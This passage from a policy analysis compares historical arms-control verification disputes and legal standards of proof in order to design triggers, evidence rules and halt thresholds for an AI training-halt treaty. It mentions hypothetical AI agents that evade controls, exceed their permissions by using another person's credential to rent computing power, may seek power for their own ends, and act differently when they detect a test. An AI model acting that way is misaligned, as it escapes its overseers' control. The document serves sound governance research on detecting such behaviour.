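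*US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) records that fourteen Americans, including technical experts, inspected a North Korean site from 20 to 22 May. They found an extensive set of empty tunnels. A second team found the tunnels unchanged a year later, and the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) describes the site as unfinished.

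The inspection took place about nine months after the first press reports and lasted three days. The inspectors did not learn what the tunnels were for, and critics noted that North Korea could still convert the site into a nuclear facility. North Korea also turned out to have a uranium enrichment programme elsewhere, so clearing one site did not mean that it was keeping its promises.

The bargain also gave governments a reason to look suspicious, since they might expect payment for access. In a dispute over an AI agent, a host state could similarly try to sell access to its logs. States would do better to set the terms of access in the agreement than to negotiate them during a crisis.

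### The 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States first raised concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. The United States later identified the missile as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces the charge through five State Department compliance reports, from 2014 to 2018.

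American officials said that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for certain missiles, and from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Together, the tests would give Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The officials released little of the underlying intelligence. Russia said that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch container, but the United States and its allies stayed away, arguing that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. Their attendance would not have settled the dispute, and inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001.

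Russia in turn charged that the launchers at American missile-defence bases in Romania and Poland could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, that American target missiles had the characteristics of banned ones, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States replied that the treaty allowed Tomahawks at sea and that the launchers on land differed from those on ships. The launcher complaint was not absurd, because it too concerned what equipment could do rather than what anyone had seen it do.

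The treaty's Special Verification Commission met about the dispute in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve it. The other NATO members sided with the United States in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. By then Russia had also suspended its participation. Neither government had conceded anything in the six years since the first complaint.

Western governments and most independent specialists believe that the American charge was true. Ukraine has since said that Russia fired the missile at Ukrainian territory, in one case from more than 1,200 kilometres away. Ukraine, at war with Russia, has an interest in saying so, but a distance measured from recovered wreckage to a launch area is better evidence of the missile's range than a static display. Russia also has less to gain from denying what the missile can do now that it has ended its promise not to deploy missiles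 of this class, which Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reported.

Krepon guesses that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away in the treaty. He thinks the range Russia stated for the missile was a cover story, much like the claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for space tracking. He calls this speculative, but it would explain why Russia never confessed. Gorbachev had wanted a further treaty enough to tear down the radar his predecessors built. Vladimir Putin had no similar reason to give up the missile, and President Trump was readily persuaded to leave the treaty.

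### Tremors near nuclear test sites

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. The organisation preparing for it, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of sensors. Small underground explosions can look like small earthquakes, which has led to two quite different disputes.

**Novaya Zemlya, 1997.** On 16 August 1997, seismic stations detected a magnitude 3.5 tremor in the Russian Arctic. Russia had been active at its test site on the island of Novaya Zemlya that month, and CIA analysts initially told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion. Russia denied this and demanded an apology, RFE/RL reported. Russia said its work at the site consisted of subcritical tests, which do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction and which the test ban treaty permits. The United States was running similar tests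 in Nevada.

Better analysis soon placed the tremor 130 kilometres away, beneath the Kara Sea. The US government nevertheless took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, could not settle the disagreement inside the government and turned to a panel of outside experts. On 4 November the CIA announced the panel's view that the tremor was "almost certainly" unrelated to the activity at the test site and was not nuclear. The panel would not say whether the tremor was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

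The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* criticised the panel for this caution, because a small aftershock at the same spot hours later was characteristic of an earthquake. It argued that the panel's evasion made the monitoring network look weaker than it was. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), a commentary by two seismologists in *Nature*, judged that the technical systems had "passed with flying colours" but that the relevant US agencies could have done better.

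The analysts correctly concluded that something was happening at the test site, but they were wrong to connect it to the tremor. A government investigating an AI incident could make a similar mistake if it learned that a developer was testing an agent's ability to evade controls, noticed strange network traffic the same week, and assumed that the test had caused the traffic.

**Lop Nur, 2020.** On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. It was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). DiNanno said China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground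 cavity so that the ground shakes less.

Decoupling means setting off an explosion in a cavity so that it appears smaller. Liang cites a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in salt once cut an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 70. In rock, which is what China has at Lop Nur, the factor would be 20 to 40, so a 400-ton blast would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The CTBTO's network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, although near known test sites it may detect much smaller ones by comparing them with recordings of past tests.

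The CTBTO's chief, Robert Floyd, responded the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that its ambassador in Vienna used that statement in his rebuttal. On 17 February the United States added that the event had a magnitude of about 2.75 and occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Floyd then said in a fuller statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at that minute, and that nobody could confidently assess the cause from this data alone.

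The two statements are compatible, but the first sounds like an acquittal to a casual reader, and China treated it as one. A technical secretariat under a halt agreement would face the same problem whenever it reported finding nothing, because a party could quote the report as proof that there was nothing to find.

Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, called the event a "probable explosion" whose signals were not typical of mining, the Star Tribune reported. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, agreed that the pattern could fit an explosion but said a natural earthquake can also produce it, especially when only one good station has recorded the event. It could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test on that date, but this does not clear China, since a careful covert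 test might leave none. A former American official who ran compliance assessments calls the charge "highly credible" in New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, but he is not disinterested, since Yeaw used to work for him.

China called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had announced in October 2025. The timing makes that suspicion reasonable, but it has no bearing on what happened at Lop Nur. The test-ban treaty provides for clarification between governments and for inspections if enough member states vote for one. Floyd pointed out that these mechanisms can't be used until the treaty enters into force, which still requires nine ratifications, including those of the United States and China.

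Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration had been holding confidential talks with China about China's arsenal and its compliance with the ban. On 30 September, the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). A week later, CNN reported that the two countries had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first (relayed in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026)). The Chinese news site Guancha added in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) that the talks had also touched on test sites but were informal and had produced no agreement.

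A visit to Lop Nur might reveal a cavity, but it would come more than six years after the event. The Nevada experiment may help more with the next dispute than with this one.

### Why some disputes ended and others did not

| Dispute | Forum | Time taken | How it ended | What most specialists now think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Standing Consultative Commission, then ministers | 6 years | Soviet admission and demolition | Charge true, feared purpose wrong |
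| 9M729 missile | Special Verification Commission | 6 years | The treaty collapsed | Charge true |
| Kumchang-ri tunnels | Direct bargaining | 9 months | Inspection | No nuclear plant there |
| 1997 tremor | US government and an outside panel | 11 weeks | The United States dropped the charge | Earthquake |
| Yellow rain | United Nations, then scientific journals | Never formally closed | The United States stopped pressing the charge | Bee droppings |
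| Alleged 2020 test | Public statements and quiet talks | Open since February 2026 | No result yet | Undecided |

Physical access settled the Kumchang-ri dispute because the question was whether certain buildings or machines were there. It would have helped less with the 9M729, where the question was how far the missile could fly. In an AI dispute, access would likewise help more with checking whether a second copy of an agent exists than with working out what the agent would have done if left alone.

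Repeated observation worked in more of the disputes, partly because it often doesn't need the accused state's permission. The radar stayed in place for six years while satellites photographed it, and researchers could go to Thailand to observe bees. But whatever shook the ground near Lop Nur lasted seconds, and seismologists have only the recordings. The nine-hour copy is more like the tremor, except that examiners could re-run the agent if the host state let them.

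The Krasnoyarsk dispute ended because Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons and the Americans would not sign one while the radar stood. Evidence alone had not been enough. American officials could make their case early on, and Katayev conceded the point privately in 1986, nearly three years before his government did so in public. The change of leadership also helped, because a new leader can blame a mistake on his predecessors. In an AI dispute, a government might blame the company just as easily, provided that admitting the incident did not also halt its whole industry.

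Governments dropped false charges fastest when one of their own officials had the authority to reopen the question. Tenet asked outsiders to review the 1997 tremor, and the charge was dropped within three months. Nobody with comparable authority did the same for the yellow rain charge, and officials repeated it for years after the evidence had begun to be discredited.

Six disputes are too few to support a rule, and they are not a fair sample. The United States made the accusation in every one, so they are weak evidence of how a dispute would go if China accused an American company. All six became public, while commissions settled other complaints in secret, and undetected violations never lead to disputes. Some verdicts in the table are also better supported than others. Shevardnadze admitted the Soviet violation, but the verdict on the 9M729 missile rests partly on intelligence that outsiders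 have never seen.

The accused governments also knew, or could find out, what they had built or tested. In a dispute over an AI agent, the host state may not know why its agent acted as it did, so new leaders might be candid and still be unable to explain the incident.

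## How much proof a finding should need

In 1997 a CIA panel called a tremor in the Arctic "almost certainly" unrelated to Russia's test site, and in 2026 an American official called the event near Lop Nur a "probable explosion". The accused governments had never agreed on what such phrases meant or how much certainty an accusation needed. A halt agreement could set a standard of proof in advance, meaning how sure the deciding body must be before it makes a finding. Scher and colleagues write only that the parties must be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction", which lets each government set its own standard.

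### Five standards, from weakest to strongest

Two international bodies have had to decide how much proof an accusation against a state needs. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN's court for disputes between states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and since 2019 it has had a team that identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria. The table adds three standards from elsewhere.

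| Standard | What it asks for | Where it appears | Rough probability (a gloss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence | Some information that deserves to be taken seriously | MIRI's draft, before states may take Protective Actions to disrupt a forbidden project | From about 10% |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable information for a prudent person to believe it | The OPCW's team; arrest warrants from international courts | From about 30% |
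| More likely than not | Stronger evidence for the claim than against it | Ordinary civil cases in many countries | Just over 50% |
| Clear and convincing | Evidence well beyond a narrow balance | The commission that settled war claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia | About 75% |
| Fully conclusive | No room for reasonable doubt | The ICJ, for charges such as genocide | 95% or more |

The percentages are only interpretations, because none of these bodies attaches a number to its standard. Some official wording also falls between two standards. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused* recounts that a joint UN and OPCW investigation said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible for a 2017 sarin attack. A government could argue for years about how much certainty "confident" implies. The IAEA's "not able to verify" does not fit any of the standards, because it describes what inspectors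 do not know.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found a newly laid minefield there. Britain took Albania to the ICJ and claimed £875,000.

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain argued mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Albania had no navy, and Britain made little effort to show that it had laid them itself. Britain's main witness said he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships a few days before the explosions. The ICJ (1949) held that this was not enough, because a charge of "such exceptional gravity" against a state required more certainty.

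Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The court ruled that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knew what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof onto it. But the victim often cannot get direct evidence from territory that another state controls, so the court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as those inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

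The circumstantial evidence was good. Albania had watched the strait closely and had fired towards British ships that May. When it learned of the minefield, it complained to the United Nations about the British sweep but neither protested against the mines nor opened an inquiry. The court's experts calculated that laying the mines so close to the shore would have taken at least two hours. On a moonless night in January 1949, they ran a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post. Observers heard the motor at 1,800 metres and saw the boat at 570.

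The court never established who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

Examiners in an AI dispute could use roughly the same method. They could re-run the agent to test whether the accused state's story was plausible, as the experts did with the boat. Unlike the boat, however, an agent might behave differently because it was in an experiment.

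### Genocide in Bosnia

In 2007 the ICJ ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide during the wars of the 1990s. Bosnia argued that the court should decide on the balance of probabilities because the case concerned a broken treaty, not a crime. Serbia asked for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court set a standard much closer to Serbia's. It required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

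The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had broken its duty to prevent it (Palassis, 2017). The breach concerned the massacre at Srebrenica (ICJ press release, *The Court affirms that it has jurisdiction to deal with the case*, 2007).

In both cases the graver accusation failed and a milder one succeeded, but the milder wording of the standard may not explain this. In the Corfu case, the court also demanded near-certainty for the milder accusation, that Albania knew about the mines, and the evidence for it was better.

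The judgment also shows how much can depend on the choice of standard. Bosnia relied on rulings from a separate UN tribunal that was trying individuals for crimes in the same wars. The ICJ treated the tribunal's findings after full trials as highly persuasive, but gave no weight to judges' earlier decisions in a case, such as issuing a warrant on "reasonable grounds". The case of one defendant, Krajišnik, shows why. In 2005 the tribunal's judges refused to dismiss a genocide charge against him because the prosecution's evidence could have supported a conviction. A year later, after hearing all the evidence, they acquitted him of genocide because they accepted that the acts had taken place but not that he had the specific intent that genocide requires.

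Examiners of an agent incident could easily end up in the same position, with the agent's acts well established and its purpose in doubt.

The ICJ also said that it prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, pays particular attention to reliable admissions against a state's own interest, and is cautious about material prepared for the case or drawn from a single source. By these rules, an activity log would carry more weight than a memo written after the complaint, and a dossier the complaining state compiled from its own intelligence would need the most caution.

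### The team that names chemical attackers

A halt agreement might need something like the OPCW's attribution team, whose expert staff establish facts and leave member states to judge compliance. The team exists because the Security Council could not agree. The OPCW's joint investigation with the UN ended in 2017, and in June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW's own staff the task of identifying attackers. Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* notes that some states thought the process circular, since the gravest cases would go back to the Security Council.

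The team's standard, set out in its first report (OPCW, 2020), is a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with other information, that would allow "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that someone was involved. The report describes this as similar to reasonable suspicion and compares it with the test the International Criminal Court applies before issuing an arrest warrant.

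The team seems to demand more than that in practice. In the same report, it concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah, and it described these conclusions as the only ones that could reasonably be reached from the information as a whole. Ruling out all other explanations is a much harder test, because a prudent person can suspect two explanations at once. The team also declined to say who gave the specific orders, because its evidence on the chain of command was not strong enough. It used the same standard for the attack on Douma, its most disputed case, where the OPCW (2023) found that chlorine had killed 43 named people.

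The fifth report, by the OPCW (2026), shows the method in detail. It concerns a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team began by writing down rival scenarios:

- Somebody released a chemical and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack to incriminate one side.
- Nobody used a chemical at all, and people faked the video footage and their symptoms.
- An aircraft delivered a chemical weapon.
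- Somebody delivered a chemical weapon in another way.

For each scenario, the team considered whether commanders or a rogue unit had been responsible, then looked for evidence that would tell the scenarios apart. It hired nine outside experts and specialists, and none of those who gave it technical assessments had worked on the incident before. They simulated more than 40,000 trajectories for the cylinder. Laboratories studied its corrosion, paint and brass valve, partly to test the claim that the incident was staged. The team also assessed 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder, injuring 35 named people.

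Examiners could test the benign explanations for an agent incident in the same way, but they would have to work faster. The Kafr Zeita investigation took 21 months, and its report came out more than nine years after the attack.

### Russia's objections

Russia, which supported the Syrian government during the war, rejects the team altogether. When the convention's members created it, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2018) argued that attributing attacks falls under the Security Council's coercive powers, and that the decision imposed obligations no state had accepted when it joined the convention. Russia's ambassador was still arguing in October 2025 that identifying attackers goes beyond the convention, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

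The OPCW replies that the convention lets the members' conference decide any matter within its scope and obliges the staff to carry out what the conference delegates. An annex on investigations of alleged use also requires inspectors to report information that might identify a weapon's origin. Britain went further in October 2025, when the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called attribution "essential" to the Council's work and urged the staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine. Russia's argument would also give Russia a veto over every attribution, because it is a permanent member of the Security Council. Its legal point may still be right, but the veto is a good reason to write the power to make findings into a halt agreement from the start.

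Other objections concern the team's methods. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Shulgin (2020) complained that the team consisted of Westerners and American allies, worked remotely, used anonymous experts and broke the chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence. A Russian paper circulated by the United Nations (2020) said that the lack of a site visit "essentially invalidates the entire investigation".

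Some of these complaints have good answers. Syria had refused the team access, so its ally could hardly fault the team for staying away. The staff behind the 2026 report came from all five of the OPCW's regional groups, though that doesn't show who served in 2020. The team protects witnesses' identities because exposure could endanger them, but this also stops outsiders from checking what the witnesses said. The custody complaint is partly justified in the Kafr Zeita case, since other people held the cylinder for more than six months after the attack before it reached the OPCW.

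Russia had dismissed the team's findings because the team lacked access. After Syria's government changed in December 2024, the new authorities gave the team full access to the country and handed over documents in September 2025. Nebenzia, in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*, answered that better relations did not make the team legitimate and that years of war had made new evidence from the sites dubious. The new authorities are not a disinterested source either, since they replaced the accused government. Security problems also kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita, and it judged that little evidence would have survived there.

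Nebenzia also alleged that the OPCW had altered an earlier report on Douma against the views of its own inspectors. The OPCW's director-general has said the evidence did not support the dissenting inspectors' views. The 2023 finding came from the attribution team, which conducted its own interviews and analyses.

Shulgin's complaint about certainty is the most relevant to a halt agreement. He quoted the first report's admission that no single chemical would "unequivocally and directly" indicate chlorine gas and its origin. The team had never promised such proof, because it relied on many pieces of evidence pointing the same way. Shulgin was in effect asking for nearly the highest standard of proof, and a state accused over an AI agent would probably do the same.

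### Who has to prove what

The standard of proof concerns how firmly a fact must be established, and the burden of proof concerns which side must establish it. At the ICJ, the side that asserts a fact must generally prove it. In an agent dispute, the complaining state would have to show that the agent had gained access or resources. If the host state replied that somebody had authorised this, it would have to produce the authorisation. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania suggested that somebody might have laid the minefield after the explosions, and its lawyer suggested that Greece had laid it. The court rejected both suggestions because Albania offered no evidence for either.

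The Corfu judgment is also useful for a host state that honestly cannot explain its agent's conduct. Under the judgment, a state asked for an explanation cannot merely plead ignorance, and it may have to describe, up to a point, what it did to find out. A host state could meet this duty by reporting its own investigation, even an inconclusive one, so saying nothing would count against it more than failing to find an explanation.

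Refusing access is harder to judge. Treating a refusal as evidence against the party that refused is called an adverse inference, but honest states have secrets too. In Bosnia's case against Serbia at the ICJ, Serbia cited military secrecy and blacked out passages in the defence council papers it submitted. Bosnia asked the court to reverse the burden of proof. The court declined, and did not order Serbia to produce the full text, observing that Bosnia had extensive other evidence. It did note Bosnia's suggestion that the court might draw its own conclusions. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events already showed.

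A host state's refusal to share an agent's training records is weaker evidence of power-seeking when innocent states would often refuse too. As an invented example, suppose examiners start with a 30% estimate that the agent was seeking power. A state whose records would confirm the charge refuses 90% of the time, and an innocent state refuses 60% of the time because its records are also valuable to a rival. A refusal should then raise the estimate only to about 39%. Now suppose the agreement lets neutral examiners read the records in a sealed room, so innocent states refuse only 15% of the time while guilty states still refuse 90% of the time. A refusal should then raise the estimate to 72%.

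A state's refusal to give examiners access is weak evidence against it unless the agreement has given honest states a safe way to cooperate. Even then, a refusal involving military agents might mean little, because some governments would not allow access under any conditions. The OPCW's team listed Syria's refusals among its obstacles and built its case from other sources, which is probably the right approach when states have no safe way to cooperate. Destroying evidence after a complaint is more suspicious, since a state could keep a sealed copy without revealing any secrets.

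Examiners should also ask what other evidence they could obtain. The Corfu court allowed more inference because Albania alone controlled the coast. In the case of the nine-hour copy, the complaining state could seek the rental records from the cloud company, so it needs to infer less about the chips than about the permissions.

### Whether graver findings need stronger proof

The ICJ's rule that the gravest charges need the strongest proof makes sense for findings of blame. Wrongly finding a state guilty of genocide does it a great injustice, and the label lasts. A breach finding under a halt agreement would be similar if it accused a government of secretly building a forbidden model and exposed it to sanctions or sabotage. Clear and convincing evidence seems a sensible minimum for such a finding.

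A trigger finding is meant to prevent harm. Applying the ICJ's rule to it would defeat that purpose, because a more dangerous incident would need more proof before anyone could act. People usually require less proof before taking precautions against a greater danger. They would evacuate a building on a weaker suspicion of a bomb than of a lesser hazard. How weak a suspicion should justify a halt depends on how much harm a mistaken halt and a missed danger would each do. The next section gives a formula for setting this threshold.

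International criminal courts require less proof for a precaution than for blame. Judges can issue an arrest warrant on reasonable grounds but can convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The comparison with a training halt is imperfect because an arrest restrains one suspect and leads to a trial, while a general halt would restrain many developers who had done nothing wrong and might have no fixed end. It therefore supports a low standard of proof for a short halt better than for a long one.

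Governments might also treat any trigger finding as an accusation, whatever the treaty called it. The host state would then fight a finding made on reasonable grounds as hard as it would fight a verdict, partly from fear that its rivals would use the finding against it in a breach case. Drafters could reduce that fear by giving trigger findings no weight in breach proceedings, much as the ICJ gave no weight to warrants. A low standard might also encourage weak complaints, though some states would be discouraged from complaining because a general halt would apply to them too.

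### The five standards and the nine-hour copy

To apply the standards to the invented case, suppose also that the host state hands over authentic logs and the engineer's dated message, and the cloud company provides its rental records. This evidence confirms what the agent did and shows no attempt to hide it. The host state withholds the training records, and nobody has re-run the agent.

A careful examiner might then put the chance that the agent exceeded what its principals allowed at about 65%. "Whatever is available" is a real defence, but it is a stretch to apply it to a credential meant for somebody else. The chance that the agent wanted computing power for its own ends might be 15%. The last column covers the variant in which the copy kept renting chips after the job was done, which might raise that chance to 40%. All three figures are illustrative.

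| Standard | Trigger covers any unauthorised gain (65%) | Trigger covers only power for the agent's own ends (15%) | Same narrow trigger, with three extra hours of rental (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence | Finding | Finding | Finding |
| Reasonable grounds | Finding | No finding | Finding |
| More likely than not | Finding | No finding | No finding |
| Clear and convincing | No finding | No finding | No finding |
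| Fully conclusive | No finding | No finding | No finding |

On these figures, the definition of the trigger matters as much as the standard of proof. If states argue only over the standard, they could end up with a strict one that still leads to findings on trivial incidents, or a lax one that leads to almost no findings.

A written instruction to stay on the company's machines would change the first column completely. The only remaining questions would be whether the instruction was genuine and whether it came before the rental. Good proof of both might meet even the fully conclusive standard. The instruction would do little to show that the narrow trigger was met, because an agent can break a rule just to finish its job.

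The withheld training records should not affect the first column, since they concern why the agent acted, not whether anyone had allowed it, but they could greatly affect the narrow trigger. With the refusal rates assumed earlier, the host state's refusal would raise the 15% estimate to 21% if it had no safe way to share the records, and to 51% if it had one. In the second case, a refusal alone could raise the estimate past "more likely than not" and stop training everywhere. That would let a host state force a halt by refusing, so an agreement should probably require some evidence from the incident itself before a refusal can decide a trigger finding.

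## The costs of a false halt and of a missed one

A body that classifies an ambiguous incident can order a false halt, stopping training over a harmless incident, or miss a trigger, letting training continue after a dangerous one. Weighing the costs of these two mistakes gives a threshold for halting.

### A threshold from two costs

If the parties halt training after a harmless incident (a false halt), they lose F compared with continuing. If they continue after a dangerous incident (a missed trigger), they lose M compared with halting. Let p be the probability that the incident is dangerous.

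- If the body halts training, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- If the body lets training continue, it is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M.

If p is the probability that a trigger occurred, M is the harm from missing it, and F is the harm from a false halt, then halting does less expected harm than continuing when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when **p is greater than F / (F + M)**. If a missed trigger is twenty times as bad as a false halt, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The factor of twenty and the numbers in the examples that follow are illustrative.

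*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) includes the same two costs in a model of a treaty that limits nuclear tests. A government reads its seismic instruments, then either challenges its treaty partner or accepts that the partner complied. F is how much worse off the government is if it challenges a partner that complied than if it accepts, and M is how much worse off it is if it accepts a partner that cheated than if it challenges.

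In the formula, p is the probability of danger, which can be much lower than the probability that an incident meets the trigger's definition. For the nine-hour copy, a careful examiner might be 65% sure that the agent exceeded its permission. But many agents that do so are only taking a shortcut to finish a job, so the chance that further training would be dangerous might be just a few per cent.

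Choosing a standard of proof for a trigger finding in effect sets a ratio between F and M. The table gives the ratio implied by each of the five standards, found by applying the formula in reverse to the rough probabilities given earlier.

| Standard of proof | Rough threshold | Costs that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence | 10% | M is 9 times F |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | 30% | M is about 2.3 times F |
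| More likely than not | 50% | M equals F |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | F is 3 times M |
| Fully conclusive | 95% | F is 19 times M |

A government that demanded fully conclusive proof before any halt would treat a false halt as nineteen times as bad as a missed danger. That is hard to defend if the danger is an AI system that nobody can control. But if a missed danger is twenty times as bad as a false halt, the threshold for halting falls below even the weakest standard of proof, which causes other problems when dangerous incidents are rare.

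### Rare dangers and frequent halts

Suppose developers report 200 incidents a year, one of which is dangerous, and examiners have a test that catches 90% of dangerous incidents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In an average year they would flag 0.9 dangerous incidents and about 10 harmless ones (5% of 199). Only about 8% of flagged incidents (0.9 out of 10.85) would be dangerous.

Since 8% is above the 4.8% threshold, a body that followed the formula would halt training about eleven times a year, and about ten of those halts would be false. If each lasted a month, training would stop for nearly eleven months of the year. On these numbers the policy is still better than never halting, because the expected loss from ten false halts and a 10% risk of missing the dangerous incident is about 12F, compared with 20F for never halting. But the policy amounts to a ban on training, and governments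 that wanted a ban would have signed a cap on compute instead. After three or four false halts, some governments would probably ignore the next one, so false halts also raise the risk that a later, justified halt fails.

A better test would help, but the kind of improvement matters.

| Test | Incidents flagged per year | Chance that a flagged incident is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | About 11 | 8% |
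| Catches 99% of dangerous incidents instead of 90% | About 11 | 9% |
| Flags 1% of harmless incidents instead of 5% | About 3 | 31% |
| Original test, then an independent second test with the same error rates | About 1.3 | 62% |

Catching more of the dangerous incidents would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, because nearly all flags come from harmless incidents. Examiners would gain more from getting better at recognising harmless incidents, such as a misconfigured test or a badly written instruction.

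The result also depends on what share of reported incidents are dangerous. The test is 18 times as likely to flag a dangerous incident as a harmless one, so if M is twenty times F, a flag justifies a halt only when more than about 1 in 360 reported incidents is dangerous. Nobody knows the real share, and the reporting rules would change it. If a treaty made developers report every minor oddity, they might report 2,000 incidents a year, of which still only one would be dangerous. Examiners would then flag about 100, each with less than a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a flag alone would no longer justify a halt.

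### What a short first halt changes

Suppose the body can order a six-day interim halt before it decides on a full halt of a month. Six days is the time outside investigators had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. If a halt's cost is proportional to its length, the interim halt costs a fifth of F. The threshold for ordering one then falls to about 1%, provided the interim halt keeps the danger from growing while examiners work.

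During the six days, examiners run the independent second test. If it also flags the incident, the chance of danger rises to 62% and a full halt is easy to justify. If it does not, the chance drops to about 0.9%, well below the 4.8% threshold for a full halt, and training resumes.

| Policy | Days without training per year | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0 | 20F |
| A month's halt after every flag | About 325 | About 12F |
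| Six days after every flag, then a month if the second test agrees | About 104 | About 6F |

The interim halt cuts the total cost by about half, even though examiners miss the dangerous incident 19% of the time instead of 10%. This reduction depends on the second test using new evidence. If a host state hands over the same redacted logs twice, both tests are likely to make the same error.

### How the IAEA sets its error rates

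IAEA inspectors can make the same two mistakes when they compare the nuclear material they measure with the amount a state has declared. They assume nothing is missing unless the gap is too large for measurement error to explain. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) sets the false alarm probability at a small value, such as 1%, to limit how many harmless discrepancies inspectors have to investigate. The 2001 edition put it at 5% or less.

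The agency commonly plans its sampling for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detecting a diversion, and a higher chance takes more work. It calculates how many items to check as n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, β is the chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items a state would have to tamper with to divert the amount that matters. For plutonium that amount is 8 kilograms, enough that the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb from it.

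If a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty at least four to obtain 8 kilograms. Inspectors would have to check 44 containers for a 90% chance of picking an emptied one, or 6 for a 20% chance, assuming that their instruments always recognise an empty container. According to the glossary, the chance of detecting a diversion is low where measurements are poor, so a state with bad equipment has more room to cheat. A developer that keeps poor logs would have a similar advantage.

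An IAEA alarm leads to questions and perhaps another inspection. The 2001 edition lists an unexplained discrepancy of 8 kilograms or more as a possible anomaly, along with a refusal to let inspectors in. Most false alarms therefore do little harm. Even the suspicion about the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, which was outside this routine, ended with a visit. If an AI treaty copied the agency's 1% false-alarm rate and 90% detection rate but required a general halt after each alarm, the 200 incidents in the example would produce about three halts a year, two of them false.

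The agency can also estimate its error rates because it has compared operators' measurements with inspectors' over many inspections. Examiners of AI incidents have no such history. They could build one by staging incidents whose causes they know, although the agent might notice the staging, as it might with re-runs.

### Two thresholds for one incident

F and M differ between governments. A general halt is likely to cost the state with the best models more than a state with weaker ones, because the leader has more revenue at risk and a lead to protect.

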